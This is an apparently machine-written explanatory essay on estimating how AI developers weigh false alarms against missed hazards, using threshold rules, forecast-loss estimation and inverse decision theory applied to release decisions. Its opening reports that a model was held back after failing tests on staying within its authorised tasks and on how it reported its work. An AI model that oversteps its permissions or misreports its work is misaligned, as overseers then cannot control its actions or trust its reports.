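# Inferring how AI developers weigh false alarms against missed hazards from their release decisions

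## Release decisions and the two errors they risk

AI companies test each new model before launch and decide whether, when and on what terms to release it. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and for how it reported on its work (Stanciuc, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, 2026).

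Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether that decision was right, and OpenAI itself may never find out, since an unreleased model has no chance to do harm or to prove harmless. The company could err in two ways. It could hold back a model that would have done no serious harm, depriving customers of a better tool and itself of revenue. Or it could release a model that does serious harm or helps somebody else do it. Better testing lowers the risk of both errors, but for any given quality of testing, a developer can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Every release policy therefore implies a judgement about how bad each error is, even if no one at the company has ever put a number on it. The question is whether an outsider can infer that number from what the company does.

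### Two decisions and two states of the world

In this section, a model is hazardous if its full release would cause or enable serious harm, and safe enough if it would not. Holding back means any decision short of full release, including a delay, restricted access or cancellation. A developer can release or hold back a model that is either hazardous or safe enough, so there are four possible outcomes.

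| | Model is hazardous | Model is safe enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Release** | Missed hazard | Correct release |
| **Hold back** | Correct restraint | False alarm |

The table has only two rows, so it groups together quite different decisions. According to Stanciuc's headline, OpenAI cancelled a launch; according to the Associated Press's, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), it delayed one. Both count here as holding back, though they would cost the company quite different amounts. The same row also includes staged release, which may be the best option for some models. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) modelled the launch of an AI model that can find flaws in software. Releasing it first to the people who patch software, and later to everyone else, beat both immediate release and a full embargo in 80 to 95% of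 their simulated runs, depending on which pair of successive models they simulated. Even without separating these options, the table allows a simple rule for when to hold back.

### The threshold rule

A loss function assigns a number to each combination of decision and outcome, with larger numbers for worse results. The simplest version assigns zero to both correct decisions. Let F be the loss from a false alarm, M the loss from a missed hazard, and p the probability that the model is hazardous, given everything the developer knows when it decides.

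1. Releasing costs M with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is pM.
2. Holding back costs F with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F.
3. Holding back is therefore cheaper when (1 − p)F < pM.
4. Divide both sides by F and write k for M/F, the cost ratio. The condition becomes 1 − p < pk.
5. Add p to both sides and divide by 1 + k. Holding back is cheaper when p > 1/(1 + k).

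The quantity on the right is the decision threshold, t. A developer that considers the two errors equally bad has k = 1 and t = 50%, so it holds a model back only if the model is more likely than not to be hazardous. At k = 19 the threshold is 5%, and at k = 99 it is 1%.

The formula can be rearranged as k = (1 − t)/t, which lets an observer infer a developer's cost ratio k from its threshold t. For cautious developers, whose thresholds are low, a small error in t produces a large error in k. An observer who takes a developer's threshold to be 2% when it is really 1% will report a cost ratio of 49 instead of 99, whereas mistaking 50% for 51% would change the ratio only from 1 to about 0.96.

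*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) traces such cost-weighted decisions from early "cost/loss" frameworks through medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer introduced the idea independently, to machine learning. Elkan (2001) stated the general principle for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, which is to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost, given a table of costs. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the resulting threshold as the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the two error costs. If a false alarm is the false positive, the threshold is F/(F + M), and dividing top and bottom by F gives 1/(1 + k).

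### Why a record shows only a ratio

Correct decisions are rarely free. A developer that rightly holds back a hazardous model still loses the sales. To allow for this, give each of the four cells its own cost and compare the two rows again. Holding back is cheaper when

A developer can make two errors when deciding whether to release a model: withholding a safe model (a false alarm) or releasing a hazardous one (a missed hazard). If p is the developer's probability that the model is hazardous, a developer that minimizes expected cost will withhold the model when (1 − p) × (cost of false alarm − cost of correct release) < p × (cost of missed hazard − cost of correct restraint).

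Each bracket is the net cost of a wrong decision, meaning its cost minus the cost of the right decision in the same state of the world. The cost ratio k is the second bracket divided by the first, and the threshold is still 1/(1 + k).

In an invented example, holding back costs a developer $50 million in lost profit whether or not the model is hazardous, and releasing a hazardous model costs it $1 billion. The net cost of a false alarm is $50 million. The net cost of a missed hazard is $950 million, because the developer would have lost $50 million by holding back anyway. So k = 19 and the threshold is 5%. If every figure were ten times larger, both net costs would grow tenfold, their ratio would stay at 19, and the developer would make the same decision about every model. Adding a fixed sum to all four cells changes nothing either, as *Untangling AdaBoost-based Cost-Sensitive Classification.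 Part I* (2015) points out for classification problems in general. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) proves that any table of four costs is equivalent to a table with a single free parameter, the threshold t, provided each error costs more than the correct decision it replaces. A release record therefore cannot reveal absolute costs, however much data it contains, because two developers with the same k and the same beliefs leave identical records even if one expects every cost to be ten times larger.

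These costs are also the developer's own. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, writes a private laboratory's objective as its profit minus the share of the harm from its release that it "internalizes", for example through lawsuits, reputation or conscience (the examples are not Commey's). Suppose the $1 billion above is a tenth of the total damage. Anyone who counted all $10 billion against the same $50 million of profit would have k = 199 and hold back at a probability of 0.5%. The developer's k of 19 reflects its incentives as well as its values, so it is not a measure of how much the company cares.

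Commey's main argument concerns the bottom row of the table. Restricting a model delays only those who can't get something comparable elsewhere. Well-funded attackers may steal, copy or buy a substitute, while the volunteers and small organisations that defend software wait. In Commey's baseline, which is assumed rather than measured, attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders about 1.43. Where that holds, even correctly restricting a hazardous model harms some people, so the net harm from a missed hazard is smaller. If restriction did more damage than release, the second bracket would be negative and no probability of hazard would justify restriction. Commey does not say that this is the usual case, and the best policy in Commey's analysis depends on the assumptions.

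The value of k may also vary, because the costs of errors can differ from case to case. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* allows for this by giving each case its own threshold. Shelving a flagship model probably costs a company more than shelving a minor update, which would lower k for the flagship and make the company look less cautious about the models that matter most. Estimating a single k for a developer requires either assuming that these differences are small or measuring them.

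### Inferring a loss function and recommending one

The same formula can be used for advice or for inference, and the two are easy to confuse. Giving advice means starting from how bad each error would be and working out what a decision-maker ought to do. Inference means working backward from what the decision-maker did to how bad they judged each error to be.

Decisions about prostate cancer can be used to reason from values to a risk threshold, or from a threshold back to values. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* starts from the judgement that missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary invasive procedure, and concludes that a patient should have the procedure only if the risk exceeds 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* infers a man's values from his threshold. If he would accept a biopsy at a 20%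 risk of cancer but refuse it at any lower risk, he regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as a needless biopsy.

Work on AI releases has so far been advisory. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, defines the same ratio, the harm of deploying an unsafe model relative to that of an unnecessary delay, and derives the same rule. Kaur then calculates how much testing a given ratio requires. Suppose a regulator sets the ratio at 100, initially thinks a model is equally likely to carry elevated or acceptable risk, and treats half the elevated rate of harmful answers as acceptable. If the elevated rate is one harmful answer per 100 test prompts, the regulator should require at least 915 prompts with no harmful answer before allowing release. If it is one per 10,000, the minimum is 92,097. These numbers are useful to someone who already knows how much worse one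 error is than the other, but they don't show what ratio OpenAI or anyone else applies.

Inferring a decision-maker's threshold requires assuming that they followed the rule, or departed from it in a way the observer can model. Using the rule to give advice doesn't require that assumption. In medicine, the threshold model of Pauker and Kassirer tells a doctor when to treat. *The threshold model revisited* describes it as fixing the probability of disease above which the doctor or patient "should choose treatment". *How do physicians decide to treat* set out to test whether doctors behave that way, noting that they often weigh benefits and harms by intuition. A company in which safety staff, product managers and executives argue over a launch is less likely to follow a consistent threshold than a single doctor. An inferred k is therefore best read as the ratio that would make the company's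 decisions consistent, if any ratio would. Finding that a developer acts on k = 19 also doesn't show that 19 is the right value.

### What knowing k would be good for

According to Stanciuc, Jain also said that OpenAI holds anything it releases to a very high safety bar. Here, a high bar means a low threshold, and so a high k. Outsiders could check the claim by estimating k from the company's release decisions. Laidlaw and Russell mention a similar use in medicine, where guidelines state how emergency doctors should weigh one treatment error against the other, and an inferred loss function shows whether doctors follow them.

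A second use is to compare developers. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was pausing some model work after finding that its forthcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Days earlier Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A decision depends on p as well as on k, so this difference does not by itself show that OpenAI was more cautious. To use invented figures, if OpenAI put the probability of serious harm at 10% and Anthropic put its own at 2%, both companies could have been acting on the same ratio of 19. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved the problem of getting developers to apply their criteria for acceptable risk consistently enough for outsiders to compare and interpret them. A cost ratio would help,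 because it separates a company's tolerance for risk from its opinion of a particular model.

Knowing a developer's loss function would also help predict its decisions. Laidlaw and Russell argue that behaviour in new situations is easier to predict from the loss function than from a list of past choices alone. If a regulator knew that a developer's risk threshold was near 5% and that the developer estimated its next model's risk at 8%, the regulator could expect the developer to hold that model back.

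### Two routes to an estimate

One way to infer how a forecaster weighs the two errors is to compare forecasts with outcomes. A forecaster who worries more about missed hazards than false alarms has a reason to overstate the danger, and over many forecasts this bias produces a pattern in the errors. This method requires stated forecasts and a record of what happened afterwards, but it doesn't require any release decisions.

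The other method infers k from the developer's decisions and beliefs. If an observer knows what probability of hazard the developer had in mind each time, t is the probability at which it switches from releasing to holding back, and k can be calculated from t. Laidlaw and Russell study this approach under the name inverse decision theory. It doesn't require outcomes, which is useful because so many of them are unobservable, but a single decision gives only a bound on k. If OpenAI had believed that GPT-6.1 Astra was 10% likely to be hazardous, its refusal to release the model would show only that k was above 9.

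No one appears to have published an estimate of k for an AI developer by either route as of December 2026. Landolt and colleagues come closest. They applied their model to Anthropic's decision to give selected partners early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, and calculated that the best head start for defenders was 24 weeks. They had to assume a cost of delay because, they write, such costs "cannot be grounded in public data". They tried a range of values and chose one from the band where the choice of head start was not trivial, so the 24-week recommendation depends on that assumption. The model could also be used in reverse, to find what cost of delay would make Anthropic's actual head start the best one. The answer would be a range, because the best head start in the model shortens in steps as the cost of delay rises, and it would hold only if Anthropic weighed the defenders'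 losses as the model does.

The tested methods come from other fields. Economists developed a way to recover a loss function from a forecaster's errors, and the first applications of inverse decision theory, by Davies and by Swartz and colleagues, concerned doctors choosing treatments based on a few test results. Both methods make assumptions about the data that may not hold for an AI company's release record.

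## Recovering a forecaster's loss function from forecasts and outcomes

Professional forecasts of the economy are often biased, with errors that lean the same way year after year. Such bias can be sensible when one kind of error is worse than the other, just as a shop that loses customers whenever it runs out of stock will order more than it expects to sell. Economists had long taken the bias as a sign that forecasters use their information badly. In *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005) instead assumed that forecasters use it well, and built an estimator of how much worse one kind of error would have to be for the observed forecasts to be the best available. An analyst could do the same with a developer's predictions of how often people will misuse its model.

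### A family of loss functions

Let f be the forecast, y the outcome and e = y − f the error. A positive e means that the forecast was too low, and a negative e that it was too high. Elliott and colleagues assume that the forecaster's loss has the form

[α + (1 − 2α) · 1(e < 0)] · |e|^p

The term 1(e < 0) equals 1 if the forecast was too high and 0 otherwise, so the bracket equals α when the forecast was too low and 1 − α when it was too high. The asymmetry parameter α lies between 0 and 1, and at 0.5 the forecaster weighs errors in both directions equally.

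If y is an amount of harm, a forecast that is too low resembles a missed hazard and one that is too high resembles a false alarm. The ratio α/(1 − α) then corresponds to the cost ratio k. At α = 0.8, for example, the forecaster treats underestimating harm by a given amount as four times as bad as overestimating it by the same amount. The match is inexact because α/(1 − α) compares numerical errors of equal size, whereas k compares two outcomes of a release decision, a missed hazard and a false alarm.

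The power p controls how fast the loss grows with the size of the error. Missing by ten incidents is ten times as bad as missing by one when p = 1 (linear loss), and a hundred times as bad when p = 2 (quadratic loss). Setting p = 2 and α = 0.5 gives ordinary squared error, which most earlier tests of forecasters assumed. The analyst must choose p in advance and estimates only α.

### From the best forecast back to α

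In the linear case, suppose a forecaster is considering raising a forecast by one small unit, and let q be the probability that the outcome falls below the forecast.

1. If the outcome falls below, the forecast was already too high and raising it adds 1 − α to the loss. The expected cost of the change is q(1 − α).
2. If the outcome lies above, raising the forecast removes α from the loss. The expected saving is (1 − q)α.
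3. The forecaster should keep going up while the saving exceeds the cost, and stop when q(1 − α) = (1 − q)α. Multiplying out gives q = α.

The best forecast is therefore the α-quantile, the number that the outcome has probability α of falling below. A forecaster with α = 0.8 reports a level of harm that the true figure has a 20% chance of exceeding, and 20% is also the decision threshold for k = 4.

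An outsider can't see q but can count how many forecasts were too high. If the forecaster always reports the α-quantile, then in the long run a share α of the forecasts will be too high, so the observed share is an estimate of α.

For other values of p, Elliott and colleagues use the general first-order condition, which states that no small change to the best forecast would help on average:

E[ v · (1(e < 0) − α) · |e|^(p−1) ] = 0

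E stands for the average over the long run, and v for an instrument, meaning anything the forecaster knew at the time. The simplest instrument is the constant 1. The forecaster knows α and picks f to satisfy this moment condition. The analyst sees f and y, and solves the same equation for α. With a constant as the only instrument, the solution is

α = (sum of |e|^(p−1) over the forecasts that were too high) / (sum of |e|^(p−1) over all forecasts)

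With p = 1, every term equals 1, so the formula reduces to the share of forecasts that were too high. With p = 2, it is the total overshoot divided by the sum of the absolute errors.

The analyst can estimate α without knowing how the forecaster produced the forecasts. Elliott and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true α as forecasts accumulate, even if the forecaster's model leaves out relevant information, provided that the forecaster fitted the model to minimise the assumed loss. The proof also assumes that α is constant and that the data's statistical properties are stable over time. These assumptions may not hold for a technology that changes every few months.

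### Twenty forecasts of harm

Suppose a developer predicts each month how many serious misuse incidents will occur the next month. After 20 months, 16 of its forecasts were too high and four were too low. With linear loss, α = 16/20 = 0.8 and k = 0.8/0.2 = 4.

The standard error of α is √(0.8 × 0.2/20), or about 0.09, which gives a 95% interval for α of 0.62 to 0.98. The corresponding values of k run from roughly 1.7 to 40. This range is lopsided because when α is near 1, the threshold is low and small errors in α change k a lot. The upper end also depends heavily on the formula used. Wilson's interval, which is more accurate for small samples, puts α between 0.58 and 0.92 and k between 1.4 and 11. With either formula, the record is decent evidence that the developer minds underestimates more than overestimates, but the size of the difference remains very uncertain.

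The choice of p can matter more than the sample size. Suppose that the 16 high forecasts each overshot by 5 incidents, and the four low ones each undershot by 20. Both total 80, so under quadratic loss α = 80/160 = 0.5 and k = 1. This would suggest that the developer is reporting the mean, without any added caution. When a quantity is usually small but occasionally very large, its mean is higher than most outcomes, and serious harm from AI may well follow that pattern. An analyst who assumes linear loss could then mistake a forecast of the mean for a strong aversion to missed hazards.

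### Testing whether any α fits

With a single instrument, some α fits any record that contains errors in both directions, so an analyst could attribute even very poor forecasts to an unusual loss function. Additional instruments make it possible to test and reject that explanation.

Under linear loss, if an instrument picks out a subset of the forecasts, the share of that subset that proved too high is an estimate of α. If the forecaster has one constant α and uses information well, these shares should agree apart from chance. Suppose ten of the 20 monthly forecasts came just after a widely reported incident. If eight forecasts in each group of ten were too high, a single α of 0.8 fits both groups. If all ten were too high after an incident and only six of the rest were, the developer may be overreacting to news, or may actually mind underestimates more when the public is watching. But 20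 months is a short record, and with 16 high forecasts in total, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 9% of the time.

The formal version is the J-test. The analyst finds the α that brings the moment conditions as close to zero as possible, giving more weight to those estimated more precisely. The weights depend on α, so the analyst starts with equal weights and repeats the calculation until the estimate of α stops changing. The J statistic measures how far from zero the conditions remain. With d instruments, the analyst compares it with a chi-squared distribution with d − 1 degrees of freedom, one fewer than d because α is estimated. To test whether the forecaster is both rational and indifferent to the direction of error, the analyst fixes α at 0.5 and uses d degrees of freedom.

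A large J shows that at least one assumption is wrong, but not which one. The forecaster may have used information badly, the loss may have a different shape, α may have changed, or the analyst may have chosen an instrument that the forecaster didn't have. Lee and Wang (2024), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments*, warn that estimates of α are highly sensitive to the choice of instruments. Six candidates allow 63 different sets. Invalid instruments lead to the wrong α however much data there is, and redundant ones add bias in small samples. Lee and Wang propose a procedure that selects the instruments automatically. It helps when there are many candidates, but it can't make up for a short record.

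### Budget deficits and economic growth

*Estimating Loss Function Parameters* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2002), the working paper behind the published article, tries the method on forecasts of G7 government budget deficits by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Deficit forecasts are politically sensitive, so there was reason to expect an asymmetric loss function. The samples were about as small as the invented one above, with 20 forecasts per series for the IMF and 18 to 21 for the OECD.

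In the IMF's forecasts for the current year, the deficits of Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were smaller than predicted in 15 or 17 years out of 20. The working paper measures budget balances, in which a deficit is a negative number, so its α for these countries is at or below 0.25, equivalent to 0.75 or more for deficits. If the linear form is right, the IMF's loss from predicting too small a deficit was at least three times its loss from predicting too large a one by the same amount. France's α was exactly 0.5, and Canada's was on the other side, at 0.65 for balances. So α differed considerably between countries, even for the same institution making the same kind of forecast. A single estimate of how an AI developer weighs false alarms against missed hazards might hide similar differences between, say, cyberattacks and biological weapons.

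Allowing for asymmetry also removed most of the apparent irrationality in the IMF and OECD forecasts. Tests at the 5% level rejected rationality in 36 cases when α was fixed at 0.5, which weights both kinds of error equally, but in only seven when α was free. Under quadratic loss, the number fell from 40 to seven. Some of the fall is probably mechanical, since a test with a constant as its only instrument can reject α = 0.5 but can't reject every α at once.

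A larger application, *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005 manuscript; final version published in 2008), studied 108 people who had each forecast US output growth for at least 20 quarters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Ninety of them underpredicted growth on average. Assuming symmetric quadratic loss, it rejected rationality for close to 30% of the forecasters. Letting α vary reduced this to about 5%, the share that a test at the 5% level would reject by chance if every forecaster were rational.

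The required asymmetry was modest. Most estimates of α lay between 0.3 and 0.5, so the loss from overpredicting growth was up to about 2.3 times the loss from underpredicting it by the same amount. That makes the explanation more believable than if it had required a ratio of 50. In a second survey, which records where its forecasters work, academics' α values were closer to 0.5 than those of forecasters in industry and banking. We would expect this if α reflects real costs, since academics have less money at stake when they make errors. But the comparison covered only six academics, 12 industry forecasters and 15 bankers.

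The test results do not establish that the 108 forecasters were rational. According to the paper, the test probably has little power in samples of this size, so it would often miss forecasters who used information badly. Asymmetry and error can also be hard to tell apart. In the paper's calculations, which were matched to the survey, a rational forecaster with strongly asymmetric loss could have a 90% chance of failing the conventional test. A forecaster whose mistakes amounted to a bias of 3.5 standard errors could go almost undetected by the same test if the asymmetry happened to offset the mistakes.

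### Asymmetry that changes with circumstances

A developer might weigh false alarms and missed hazards equally when it expects little harm and very unequally when it expects a lot. A single constant α would then average these attitudes and obscure the unequal weighting at high expected harm, where it matters most.

Economists have tried two ways of relaxing the assumption. Patton and Timmermann's *Testable Implications of Forecast Optimality* (2005) showed that an analyst who assumes more about the outcome can assume less about the loss. If the spread and shape of the uncertainty around the outcome stay constant, a rational forecaster's one-step errors may be biased, but this period's error shouldn't help to predict the next one, whatever the shape of the loss function. This tests whether the forecaster uses information well, but it doesn't show how heavily the forecaster weighs either kind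 of error. To estimate those weights too, their *Testing Forecast Optimality under Unknown Loss* developed a flexible loss function and applied it to the Federal Reserve's forecasts. The function joins several quadratic curves end to end, and lets their shape depend on circumstances such as the level of growth as well as on the forecast error. This flexibility requires a lot of data, and Patton and Timmermann found that the associated test became reliable only with about 1,000 observations or more.

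Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2019), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, offer a leaner alternative. They treat each forecast as a quantile whose level moves with some variable s that the forecaster could observe, according to the formula

quantile level = Φ(θ₀ + θ₁s)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which keeps the level between 0 and 1. The analyst estimates the two θ values using moment conditions like those above. If θ₁ is zero, the level is constant, as in the original linear method.

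Schmidt and colleagues applied this to 176 of the Federal Reserve's forecasts of US growth one quarter ahead, from 1969 to 2012. Forecasts made late in the preceding quarter were consistent with a constant quantile of 0.59. For those made in the middle of that quarter, a constant quantile fitted poorly (p = 0.05), but one that rose with predicted growth fitted well (p = 0.49). The estimates, θ₀ = −0.10 and θ₁ = 0.11, imply a quantile of about 0.46 when the Federal Reserve predicted no growth and about 0.63 when it predicted 4%. With linear loss, this would mean that forecasting too low was weighted 0.85 times as heavily as forecasting too high by the same amount when predicted growth was zero, and 1.7 times as heavily when it was 4%. The evidence that the quantile exceeds 0.5 at high predicted growth is stronger than the evidence that it falls below 0.5 at negative growth, where the confidence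 bands mostly include 0.5.

They also studied 2,192 daily rainfall forecasts for London from a European weather centre's computer model. They used expectiles, which generalize the mean as quantiles generalize the median, and found that the model tended to overstate rainfall when it predicted extreme rain. A weather model has no preferences, so this tendency may come from the people who tuned it or from how it was built. Estimates of this kind describe how forecasts relate to outcomes, and interpreting them as someone's preferences requires further argument.

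### One quantile, many loss functions

Even with unlimited data and a perfectly rational forecaster, α may not reveal the costs of the errors. Lieli, Stinchcombe and Grolmusz (2019), in *Unrestricted and controlled identification of loss functions*, point out that linear loss belongs to a much larger family, all of whose members lead to the same forecast:

[1(y < f) − α] · [ψ(f) − ψ(y)]

Here ψ can be any continuous, strictly increasing function. Choosing ψ(x) = x gives linear loss. Other choices amount to measuring the outcome on a different scale, such as the logarithm of the number of incidents. The forecast stays the same because changing the scale doesn't change the order of the outcomes. If there is an 80% chance of fewer than 50 incidents, there is also an 80% chance that the logarithm will be below the logarithm of 50. Lieli and Stinchcombe (2012), in *On the Recoverability of Forecasters'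 Preferences*, use this change of scale to show that no set of forecasts, however varied, is enough to distinguish the members of the family.

These loss functions can differ greatly. If 100 incidents occur, forecasts of 10 and 190 are both wrong by 90. The table shows how much worse the low forecast is than the high one for three forecasters who all have α = 0.5 and would therefore all report the median.

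| Scale on which the forecaster measures harm | Loss from forecasting 10, divided by loss from forecasting 190 |
|---|---|
| Number of incidents (linear loss) | 1 |
| Logarithm of the number | 3.6 |
| Square of the number | 0.38 |

An analyst who assumed linear loss would report k = 1 for all three. For errors of this size, that value would be right for one, too low for another and too high for the third.

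For near misses, α/(1 − α) still gives the ratio of the loss from an underestimate to the loss from an equal overestimate, because any smooth ψ is nearly a straight line over a short distance. If the developer with 16 high forecasts out of 20 reports quantiles, it would regard a slight underestimate as about four times as bad as an equally slight overestimate. But the estimate doesn't show how bad the developer would consider predicting ten incidents when 1,000 occur, and large misses are the ones people worry about in AI safety.

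Lieli and colleagues showed that this problem affects the original application too. The published article had concluded that, for some countries, underpredicting the deficit carried up to three times the loss of overpredicting it, which holds only if loss is linear. Using the IMF's forecasts for France, they re-estimated α with ψ set to different powers of the deficit. The estimate fell from 0.46 with a power of 0.25 to 0.33 with a power of 3, each with a standard error of 0.11, and none of the estimates differed significantly from 0.5 at the 5% level. But combined with their different scales, these similar values of α give loss functions that are lopsided in opposite directions.

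The J-test can't determine which scale is right. Switching to another ψ multiplies the moment condition by a factor that depends only on the forecast. The forecaster knew the forecast, so that factor can also be part of a valid instrument. The same equation can therefore represent either a new loss function with the old instrument or the old loss function with a new instrument.

Quadratic loss has a similar problem, because many other loss functions also make the mean the best forecast. Lieli and colleagues prove that these functions can be distinguished in principle, because they lead to different answers when forecasters must choose from a limited menu, as when a stock analyst must say buy, hold or sell instead of naming a price. Limiting the menu doesn't distinguish loss functions in the quantile family. Lieli and colleagues describe such cases as extremely rare among all possible loss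 functions, but one of them is the form that economists commonly assume.

An analyst could still defend the linear form with an argument from outside the data. Within the quantile family, only the linear form makes the loss depend on the error alone, regardless of the level of the outcome. The analyst would therefore have to argue that predicting 10 incidents when 20 occur is exactly as bad as predicting 1,000 when 1,010 occur. That is plausible if the developer uses the forecast to decide how many people to put on incident response, where each missing or idle worker costs about the same. It is much less plausible if ten more incidents could trigger an investigation, or if the harm from each incident grows with the total. Lieli and colleagues say that the loss-estimation studies they know of don't make this argument. Schmidt and colleagues prefer to report only the quantile, without inferring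 a loss function. For AI developers, "this company's misuse forecasts behave like 80th percentiles" would be a more defensible finding than "this company considers missed hazards four times as bad as false alarms".

### Forecasts about AI

The method could apply to any numerical AI forecast whose outcome can be observed later, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill, the number of accounts it will help to commit fraud, or the damage from a given type of misuse. The forecast could come from the developer or an outside evaluator. Capability scores are probably the easiest case, because they can be measured whether or not the company releases the model. Forecasts of harm are harder to use because people act on them. If a developer predicts heavy misuse, adds a filter and then sees little misuse, the forecast will count as too high, even if it was right about the model without the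 filter. The analyst would need forecasts that specify which mitigations will be in place.

The linear method fails badly on probabilities, which safety discussions often use. Suppose a developer says 20 times that there is a 5% chance of a serious incident, and one incident occurs. The forecasts were exactly right on average. But the forecast of 0.05 was above the outcome of 0 in the 19 cases without an incident, so the linear estimate is α = 19/20 and k = 19. The quadratic version gives the sensible answer, α = 0.5 and k = 1, because the 19 overshoots of 0.05 add up to 0.95, the same as the single undershoot.

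With quadratic loss, the first-order condition for a yes-or-no event implies that the odds a forecaster states equal k times the odds the forecaster believes. A safety team with k = 4 that believes the chance of an incident is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, would state odds of 4 to 19, which is about 17%. If events to which the team gave 17% happened 5% of the time over a long enough record, an analyst could infer k = 4, assuming that the team wasn't mistaken and that quadratic loss was the right form.

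That k would reflect the preferences of the people who wrote the forecast. Executives who know that their safety team inflates its risk estimates may discount them before deciding on a launch. The company's release decisions would then reflect a lower cost ratio than its forecasts.

A bare decision to release or hold back contains no number f, so there is no error e to measure. Treating a release as a forecast of "safe" and holding back as a forecast of "hazardous" doesn't solve this, because the first-order condition requires a forecast that can be adjusted slightly, and a yes-or-no forecast can't be. The ratio of false alarms to missed hazards doesn't reveal k either. If ten models each have a 30% chance of being hazardous, a developer with k = 4, whose threshold is 20%, would hold back all ten, and so would a developer with k = 400. Both would produce about seven false alarms and no missed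 hazards.

Yes-or-no choices have an advantage over numerical forecasts because a single threshold captures everything about the loss function except its scale, leaving no hidden ψ. But Lieli and Stinchcombe show that determining the threshold exactly requires cases in which the forecaster's probability comes arbitrarily close to it from both sides.

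## Recovering a cost ratio from release, delay and mitigation decisions

One release decision is enough to put a bound on a developer's cost ratio, provided an outsider knows how likely the developer thought it was that the model was hazardous. Call that probability q. A developer that minimises expected cost holds back when q is above its threshold, 1/(1 + k), and releases when q is below it. Solving for k gives two rules:

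- Holding back at q implies that k is above (1 − q)/q.
- Releasing at q implies that k is below (1 − q)/q.

The quantity (1 − q)/q is the odds against the model being hazardous. If a developer held back a model with a 5% probability of being hazardous, the odds were 95 to 5, so k is above 19. If it released another model at 2%, the odds were 98 to 2, so k is below 49. Together, the two decisions put k between 19 and 49 and the threshold between 2% and 5%.

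A third decision narrows this range only if the model's q falls inside it. A decision on a model at 3% would narrow it, because releasing the model would put k below about 32 and holding it back would put k above that. Holding back a model at 10% would show only that k is above 9, which the outsider already knew. Decisions can also contradict each other. If a developer released a model at 6% and held one back at 3%, k would have to be both below 16 and above 32. Either the costs differed between the two models, the outsider has the wrong probabilities, or the developer didn't follow a threshold.

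An outsider who knows only the developer's average belief can sometimes still bound k. Suppose a developer holds back 30% of its models and thinks that 6% of all its models are hazardous. Every model it holds back has a q of at least t. Even if every other model has a q of zero, the average q is at least 0.3t, so t can't exceed 6%/0.3, or 20%, and k is at least 4. *Revealed Information* (2024) solves the general problem of finding which combinations of costs and prior beliefs could have produced an observed pattern of actions, using the example of a judge who may know something about defendants' risk of reoffending. This approach rules out some combinations but usually leaves many. In the developer example, a k of 4 and a k of 400 both fit.

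### Inverse decision theory

Laidlaw and Russell studied how precisely an observer can recover the threshold t from many decisions. The four costs in the release table reduce to t, so the observer has only one number to estimate.

To estimate t, the observer lists the decisions in order of q. A developer that follows the rule releases when q is below t and holds back when q is above it, so t could be any number between the highest q at which it released and the lowest q at which it held back.

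This works only if some of the decisions were hard. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of deciding whether to quarantine a traveller who may have a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine a traveller who tested negative on a perfectly accurate test, so that decision doesn't show how anyone weighs freedom against public health. People might disagree about a traveller who has some symptoms and no test result, and their disagreement would show how they weigh the two. If every case is certain, the decisions show only that t lies between 0 and 1. Laidlaw and Russell prove that any method of estimating t will then, for some values of t, be off by nearly 0.25 at least half the time, however many decisions it uses.

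AI developers make many easy decisions, which reveal little about their cost ratio k. If a company releases 50 minor updates and gives each a 0.1% chance of being hazardous, the 50 decisions together show only that its k is below 999. One release that divided the company's safety staff could narrow the estimate of k more than all 50 did.

How fast the estimate improves depends on how often hard cases arise. Suppose the observer wants to be within ε of the true threshold, with a probability of failure no greater than δ. Let d be the density of decisions near the threshold, so that at least a share dε of all decisions falls within ε below t, and at least the same share within ε above it. The number of decisions m that is enough follows in two lines:

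1. The chance that none of the m decisions lands within ε below t is at most (1 − dε)^m, which is at most e^(−mdε), and the same is true above t.
2. The chance of missing at least one side is therefore at most 2e^(−mdε), which is no greater than δ once m ≥ ln(2/δ)/(dε).

Once at least one decision falls on each side, every value of t that fits the record is within ε of the true value. The number of decisions required is proportional to 1/(dε), so halving the permitted error doubles the data needed. By comparison, halving the error in an estimated average takes about four times the data. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can improve on their formula by more than a constant factor.

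The theorem assumes that the decisions are independent draws from a known distribution and that the observer can calculate q for each one. Laidlaw and Russell concede that observers rarely know the distribution in practice. Independence is also doubtful for AI, because a developer's successive models usually resemble each other, and so do the arguments about whether to release them.

An observer who suspects that k differs between types of decision can split the record by type and estimate a threshold for each. Laidlaw and Russell propose this as a test of fairness, for example to check whether a doctor applies the same threshold to patients with and without insurance. An observer could likewise separate a developer's decisions about cyberattacks from its decisions about biological weapons, though each estimate would rest on fewer decisions.

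### Developers that use their evidence imperfectly

A real company may overlook evidence or misjudge it. Laidlaw and Russell analyse two kinds of imperfect decision-maker whose thresholds an observer can still recover.

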